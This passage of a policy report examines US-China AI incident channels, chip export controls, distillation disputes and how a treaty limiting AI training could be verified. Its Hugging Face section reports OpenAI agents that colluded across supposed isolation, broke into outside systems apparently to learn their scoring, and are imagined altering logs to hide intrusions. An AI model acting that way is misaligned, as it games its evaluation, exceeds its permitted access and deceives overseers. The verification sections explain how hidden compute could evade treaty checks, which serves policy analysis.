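California's reporting duty, in Senate Bill 53, also has gaps. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state's emergency services office, which has no role in foreign policy. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that copied a Chinese ministry's files without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside the rule, even though it could cause a diplomatic crisis.

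The missing threshold is the hardest part to agree on. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country should trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, and each could reveal something about what the sender's models can do. Limiting warnings to the harms Chan describes would reserve the channel for emergencies, but the other country would already be suffering the harm when the warning arrived.

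A government is also more likely to use the channel when the other side can see the incident. If an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese power company, Washington has a strong selfish reason to explain, because Beijing may discover the intrusion and take it for an attack. If the agent escaped inside an American laboratory and never reached China, Washington loses nothing by staying silent. Yet a report of that escape may be the more useful warning, since a Chinese laboratory could be about to make the same mistake. The channel will probably work better for calming crises than for sharing lessons, unless the governments set up a separate routine exchange for those lessons.

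A state could also lie through the channel, blaming an escaped agent for its own deliberate attack on a rival. Such a lie would make later true warnings harder to believe. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the receiving government would not know at first which had happened. It would have to judge by whether the activity stopped when the sender said it did and whether the logs matched the damage.

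As of mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the early stages can take. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives most of the dates. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

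A fuller explanation came five weeks later, on 26 August 2026, when METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the exercise's scoring worked.

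The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it. The attack was public for at least four days before OpenAI made that connection. During that time, no government channel could have conveyed the correct explanation, because nobody had it.

In the actual case, a US-China channel would have changed little even after 20 July. Both companies are American, and nothing suggests that Beijing suspected an attack on China. But Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face, so a warning that day could have prompted them to check their files for changes.

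An incident channel could have mattered much more if the agents had broken into a hospital network in Shanghai. If the dates had been the same, Chinese investigators would have found the intrusion by 16 July, apparently coming from American computers, with logs altered to hide it. They would have had good reason to suspect an American intelligence agency. Without a channel, the Chinese government might have accused Washington publicly, and American officials, knowing nothing about OpenAI's agents, would have sincerely denied it. OpenAI's discovery on 20 July would then have looked like a convenient excuse.

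With an incident channel, China could have asked on 16 July whether an American company was running tests that might explain the intrusion. American officials could then have asked the few companies whose agents were capable of it. OpenAI might have traced the intrusion to its own agents some days sooner, and an honest reply of "we don't know yet, but we are checking" would have been more believable than a flat denial. A channel for questions may be as valuable as one for warnings, especially when the victim notices first. But the United States could give a useful answer only if it had the authority to make companies respond quickly.

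In the other agent incident that VOA describes, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not a party to the channel, so even a perfect US-China arrangement would not have helped it.

### Liu Chong's proposal

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. Shared terms are useful because officials might otherwise use the same words to mean different things. Levels of response are needed because a channel that treats every incident alike will either escalate minor incidents to ministers or leave emergencies with junior staff.

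Definitions of "loss of control" vary widely, and "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to censorship. Unless the governments first agree on what the term means, China might report AI-generated rumours about its leaders as a security incident, and the United States would probably refuse to treat them as one. A short list of events, such as an AI agent entering a foreign computer network without permission, would be easier to agree on than a general definition of AI risk.

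The levels could work as follows. The examples and deadlines are invented to illustrate the idea and are not Liu's.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent escapes a test but stays inside the company's systems | Experts discuss it at their next regular meeting |
| 2 | An agent enters computers in the other country without causing serious harm | Notice within a day, then technical contact |
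| 3 | An agent shuts down a hospital or part of a power grid | Notice within an hour, with ministers informed |
| 4 | An incident affects nuclear command and control | The two leaders speak as soon as possible |

The last row is based on Sisson's comment to VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems. The imagined break-in at the Shanghai hospital would start at level 2 and move to level 3 if the hospital's computers stopped working.

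Levels would make the response more predictable, but officials would have to choose one before they knew the facts. Nuclear regulators have had this problem with their seven-level accident scale. Japanese authorities first rated the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 only a month after it began. An AI channel should therefore let a government send a warning without a rating and add one afterwards.

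### Nuclear accidents and hotlines

The closest model for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

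The convention covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and then provide information that helps others limit the harm. Each party names a contact point available at all hours. A state can supply some information in confidence.

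An AI channel could easily use the same permanent contact points, short first notice and protection for confidential details. Its scope could also be limited, perhaps by beginning with civilian systems. The convention leaves accidents with nuclear weapons to voluntary notification, which made it easier for military powers to accept.

The main difference is that other countries can detect radiation themselves. Instruments in Sweden could detect the Chernobyl fallout whether or not Moscow admitted the accident, so the Soviet government could gain only a few days by keeping quiet. A foreign country can often detect an intrusion by an AI agent but may not be able to tell who is responsible, and it cannot detect an escape that stays inside a company.

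Even when other countries can detect a radioactive release, the state responsible may not admit to it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility, and no state sent a notification under the convention, which has no penalty for failing to notify.

Hotlines have worked best when officials used them often. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text rather than speech, to reduce misunderstandings, and operators tested it every hour. The leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanently staffed centres, which have since exchanged thousands of routine notices about missiles and inspections, so their staff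 did not have to learn the system during an emergency.

The United States and Russia extended the use of those centres to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived but did not resolve the dispute. A reliable line can remove doubt about what a government said, but it cannot ensure that the other government replies truthfully.

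China's record with American hotlines is worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

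These cases have at least two causes. Chinese officers may be unwilling to speak before the party leadership has decided what to say, and a better phone line would not change that. The Chinese government also suspends contact to show displeasure. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in Woodside. American officials tend to want a line for crises, while Chinese officials tend to treat contact as a sign that relations are good.

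An AI channel could avoid part of this problem if technical staff ran it and exchanged routine written messages every week. A duty officer could confirm receipt of a warning without waiting for a political decision, and the two governments could agree in advance that confirming receipt is not an admission of anything. They could also agree to keep the channel open during other disputes. It is now part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it just when each side is most suspicious of the other. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

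## Export controls, model copying and the argument for keeping a lead

While the United States negotiates with China over AI incidents, it is trying to keep Chinese developers behind. It restricts the chips they can buy or rent and accuses them of copying American models. Supporters of this policy say a lead gives the United States time to be careful. Chinese officials reply that a slowdown on these terms would make American dominance permanent.

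### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls also apply to many chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because their makers use American technology.

The first rules restricted chips based partly on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling chips to China that had slower links but were otherwise almost as powerful. A year later BIS switched to performance density, which measures a chip's computing performance relative to its size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

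Under these rules, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could still pay to use them in data centres abroad. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes this gap. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

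BIS moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026 with a rule that was due to take effect on 19 November. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this total can come from one data centre or several linked ones, and that a data centre may need authorisation for chips it already has if it starts renting them to Chinese customers.

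TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for research or a modest service, but would struggle to train a frontier model on them quickly enough to be useful.

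The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. If a data centre withholds information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

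This is not a complete ban. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will review applications case by case, so officials can be stricter or more lenient without rewriting the rule. A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would work poorly for a single training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data, but better for answering users' questions.

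### Mixed signals in both capitals

The Trump administration's policy on chips is mixed. Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a step below them. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that his administration had also held back from tougher action on smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying models. Two months later, the administration produced the rule on overseas data centres.

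BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department was therefore tightening a control while he prepared to negotiate with China over AI, so officials don't divide neatly into those who want trade and those who want restrictions. The division is easier to see in the administration's decisions than in its members' public disputes.

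Trade explains some of the hesitation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and can restrict exports in retaliation. The Affiliates Rule, an American export control, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half. *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (Hill, 2025) reports that Washington suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of its trade negotiations with Beijing.

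China has responded mainly by trying to rely less on American chips. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. That leaves Chinese developers with less computing power now, but it also reduces what Washington can offer or threaten later. Xi still met Trump three days after the November rule came out.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which can save the copier much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers.

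In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, including Claude and GPT, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Anthropic had made the same charge in February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment and request data, and information from other companies.

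Evidence like this can show that someone broke a company's terms on a large scale, but it is weaker on how much the copiers gained, because a count of exchanges does not show what a model learned from them. The accuser also holds most of the records and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic used the accusation in July to argue for tighter export controls, saying that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

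China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Chinese officials have since also argued that banning distillation would itself be an unfair trading practice. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the charge about fake accounts. American companies are also in a weak position to claim that nobody may learn from others' work without permission, since they trained their own models on huge amounts of text without the owners' consent.

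Blocking access without harming ordinary customers is difficult. In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to Anthropic's strongest models, after the Trump administration pressed the company to disable two of them over a hacking incident linked to China. Such a suspension stops new copying, but it also cuts off hospitals and companies in allied countries and cannot recover answers that a competitor has already collected.

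### The argument for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. It proposes slowing AI progress in three steps. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

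He does not want China to benefit from the delay. He asked Washington to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". He fears that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate the democracies militarily, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish report. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the essay in general but did not address its points about China.

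In this argument, the lead lets American companies slow down without immediately falling behind. Amodei therefore accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow on their own (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). The lead also gives the United States bargaining power, because China has more reason to accept limits on both countries if it expects to stay behind.

He has kept this position since the September summit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, welcomes the incident channel but still argues for both coordination and "holding the line on export controls". He also asks Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

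Even people who share Amodei's fear of falling behind have questioned the military premise. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Having a model a few months better would not obviously win a war, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

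### The Chinese answer

The foreign ministry dismissed the September essay as fearmongering. State newspapers were harsher. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, and *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes a further charge from *Global Times* that the proposal would exclude China from global AI governance.

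Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the firm's podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The claim about dominance should therefore be tested separately from the insults.

This is correct if both countries slow down. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries then halve their speed. Chinese developers would need 14 months to reach today's American level, so the gap in time would double. Export controls would make it harder for China to use the slower period to catch up. A Chinese official could reasonably see such a deal as a promise to stay behind the United States.

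The claim is wrong for the first two steps, because American companies would slow down and China would not have to, so the gap would shrink. Chinese newspapers also wrote little about this part of the proposal, at least in the passages that foreign reports quote.

The charge of self-interest is partly fair. Cheap Chinese models threaten Anthropic's sales, and the company would gain if the United States made them harder to build. But a profit motive doesn't easily explain why Anthropic delayed its own next model, since the delay puts it at a disadvantage to OpenAI and Google. Its proposal could also be sound even though the company would benefit from it.

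Amodei's language about China may have made agreement harder. A freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites research showing that people resist cooperating with an adversary against a shared threat when others describe the adversary negatively. The research was on the public, not leaders, who sometimes bargain with governments they have denounced.

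### Whether a lead of months leaves room to slow down

If the United States slows AI development to work on safety while China carries on as before, the time it gains before China catches up equals its initial lead, however much it slows. Suppose the lead is seven months and American developers slow to half speed. China catches up after 14 months. In that time American developers make the progress that would normally take seven months, so they gain seven months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of their normal speed, China catches up after a little over nine months, and they again gain seven.

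Amodei wants a year or two, but in November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 12-month lead would just cover his minimum if the United States used all of it. If all American developers copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up about a ninth to a quarter of their lead.

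The argument for the opposite policy is based on how short the US lead is. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead.

Both views assume that China would keep its present speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they learn from American models through distillation, published research, proven efficiency gains and sometimes theft. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

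If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow and would slow down too. American companies could then delay for somewhere between seven and 14 months without losing their lead. The upper figure reaches Amodei's minimum, but it is optimistic, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that American companies have already released. ChinaTalk's estimate is also a judgement, since nobody has observed a world without fast-following.

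The effect of a US slowdown on its lead over China depends on which activities slow. If American developers hold back finished models for six months of testing, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the underlying gap may hardly change. But American developers can still use the unreleased models to build their successors, so the delay does little to reduce the danger from self-improving AI. Limits on computing power or automated research would address that danger more directly, but the US would lose some of its lead.

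The United States could probably accept limits of this kind and still keep a lead. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at about 16 times China's, while Epoch AI's figures imply about seven times. If the United States gave up half of its computing power, it would still have between three and a half and eight times as much as China. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

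With a lead of months, the United States could therefore begin slowing down alone, through waiting periods, better security and more testing, but it could not finish a safety programme that needs two years. The United States would need China to take part before the lead ran out, so it is very important how export controls affect China's willingness to join.

### Whether controls help or hinder a bargain

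An export control can preserve a lead or serve as an offer in a negotiation, but the same control can't easily do both. If Washington will keep its chip restrictions whatever China does, China gains nothing on chips by accepting limits. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for limits, but relaxing them would shrink its lead.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees with Beijing that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a slower pace. This threat gives China a reason to bargain only if China believes that the United States would drop it once China agreed.

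An unequal deal also requires a greater perceived danger to hold. In the earlier two-state example, each country got 5 from mutual restraint, and a lone racer's risk of catastrophe had to reach 5% before restraint was worthwhile. If the terms gave China only 2, the risk would have to reach 8%. The United States could close this gap by making a better offer or by convincing Chinese leaders that the danger is greater, but it controls only the offer.

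The diplomatic record gives some support to both sides of the argument. Chip controls dominated the failed Geneva talks of 2024, while the two governments made progress on the incident channel in September 2026 after leaving chips out of the discussion. Controls evidently don't prevent China from exchanging warnings, which requires few concessions, but they could still prevent it from accepting limits on its strongest models.

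American leverage is also likely to fade. Huawei already supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, and the restrictions give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Tighter controls invite retaliation too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres rely on China for many components as well as rare earths.

The two governments have already suspended one control, the Affiliates Rule, as part of a deal, but they have not tried this for AI safety. A workable offer might relax specific chip restrictions in stages as China accepted specific limits, and reimpose the restrictions if China broke those limits. Case-by-case licensing would make this easy to administer. Amodei's plan would not allow it, and people who share his view would object that China could keep the chips after abandoning the limits.

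### What rivals can share safely

Some cooperation needs no such trade, because it gives away little that affects the race. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

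AI safety research is hard to separate from the technology it is meant to make safe. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work for the risks of a joint project: it might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

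| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm a stated fact | Avoidable if both sides limit what they check | Possible, especially about chips and data centre security | A hidden flaw could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols and standards | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already know the subject | Low if they avoid national security details | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to their advantage |
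| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since the same tools serve other research | Possible, but the rival's progress is easier to notice | Depends on the system; testing software is mostly safe | Misuse of computing power, or planted flaws |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, if developers train towards a test | Possible through methods that draw out a model's best performance | High for cyber weapons, low for false or biased content | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

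Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the two easier areas for cooperation. In verification, the parties can develop ways to confirm a narrow claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, without learning how to train a better model. They could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder for either side to hide one. The work could still reveal sensitive chip details, so hardware needs more caution than software.

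Protocols are the safest place to start. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, what an incident report should contain, and what steps a developer should take when a model exceeds a danger threshold. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights, if each country keeps its actual defences secret. American and Chinese experts have already worked together to set out shared knowledge in the International AI Safety Report.

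The risks of sharing infrastructure depend on what is shared. A common software framework for running tests would let each country interpret the other's results while revealing little sensitive information. A shared computing cluster could support safety experiments on large models, but a participant could also use it to develop something harmful. The cluster would be particularly hard to reconcile with American export controls if it gave Chinese researchers access to advanced chips.

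Evaluations are the most sensitive to share because a good test of a dangerous ability is also a guide to building it. Asking models to think step by step raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A rival who learned a better technique could do the same. Tests of hacking might also reveal which weaknesses a government worries about. The two sides could instead share methods for detecting whether test questions were in a model's training data, or work on tests for bias and false answers.

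These judgements date from April 2025 and concern the risks of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much each project would improve safety, and the least risky projects may not be the most useful. They also assess broad areas, so officials would have to examine a particular project before approving it.

American and Chinese researchers already do some AI safety work together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author. American export rules also generally exempt published research.

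Bessent hopes to exchange methods for testing models, which falls into the hardest of the four areas. He and his Chinese counterparts could still make the exchange manageable by dividing each test into parts. For a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, they could share how they choose testers, how they compare results with what people achieve without AI, and how they decide when a score is alarming. Each country would keep secret the questions, the correct answers and the prompts that produced the most dangerous results.

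## How an agreement to limit AI could be checked

Neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back its own developers without a way to check whether the other is doing the same. Inspectors, satellites and informants can observe chips, their electricity use, the buildings that house them, the factories that make them and the people who build the models.

Software is much harder to observe than the chips it runs on. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a portable hard drive, and a new training method may be an idea in one engineer's head. An advanced AI chip costs about $30,000, uses roughly as much electricity as a household, and comes from one of very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan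 makes almost all the advanced processors.

Most proposals limit compute as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. Limiting those abilities directly would be better, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

### The MIRI draft

Researchers at MIRI published one of the most detailed designs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It contains a full treaty in 15 articles, with the United States and China as leading members.

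The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used nearly six times the maximum to train Kimi K2.5. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

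Each country would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

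Two of these factory checks would be awkward for China and the United States. TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which China claims, so the draft suggests a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections. American inspectors would also need access to China's chip plants.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let a developer do more with the same chips. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under supervision.

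An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, though the body's director could change a threshold for 30 days in an emergency. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would promise not to retaliate against necessary and proportionate action.

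The consensus rule seriously weakens this procedure, because either of the two main powers could block a finding against itself. The remaining threat would be sabotage, much as in the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, though the treaty would still give both sides better information, which could make an attack based on a mistake less likely. The treaty's exit clause is also not very credible. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and a great power determined to leave would probably refuse.

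Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and sketch six stages towards it:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.
2. The governments open secure lines, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
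3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to solve the safety problems.
6. The world builds superintelligence under continued supervision.

The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons resembles part of the first stage, and the incident channel part of the second. Advance notice of training runs would be a modest next step because it needs no foreign inspectors.

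### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a developer might get 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in about 29 days and a hundred in about 290.

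| H100-equivalents at the site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Operations possible in a year | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | A large cooling plant and a steady 10-megawatt load |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 100 | 290 days | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 × 10²³ | Two servers in a room |

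A cheat willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips to reach the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that even 16 chips could reach it in two years, because they assume 50% utilization and less precise arithmetic, which doubles a chip's speed.

The size of site that checks need to detect depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Two of the other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A secret run of that size would need about 80,000 chips for a year, which is much harder to hide. But that limit would also allow a run about 16 times the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. With today's methods, a more cautious limit is harder to check.

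Better algorithms make an agreement to limit AI harder to check each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the results of a 10²⁴-operation training run with 1.1 × 10²³ operations after two years, which would take 100 chips about a month. After four years, the developer would need 1.2 × 10²² operations, which would take 16 chips about three weeks.

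The draft's numbers are therefore out of date. They are based on the algorithms of mid-2025, and if the trend has continued, the same ability now takes less than a quarter as many operations. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A treaty would need either a threshold that falls over time or effective limits on research.

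### What could stay hidden

Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, the power used by about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Sites above this size usually have cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that on many hotels and offices. The 10,000-chip figure relies on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

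These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Satellites alone could therefore miss a site more than 100 times larger than a patient cheat would need under the MIRI draft.

Ownership records would narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100 chips. Smuggled chips are a particular problem for checking China, because their owners already have reasons to hide them.

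Some places to hide AI training are less practical than they sound. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model on the seabed with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, and a Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial data centres underwater.

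Repairs would be the main obstacle to hiding a data center under the sea. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians cannot enter a sealed capsule to replace a cable. A rich state could install many spare parts and accept long delays, but other countries might notice the construction, because only 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think underground sites or disguised factories on land are more likely.

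### The methods of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of checks: on-chip records, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Its conclusions are fairly hopeful, but they concern the use of thousands of chips for several months and do not extend to clusters of 16 or 100 chips.

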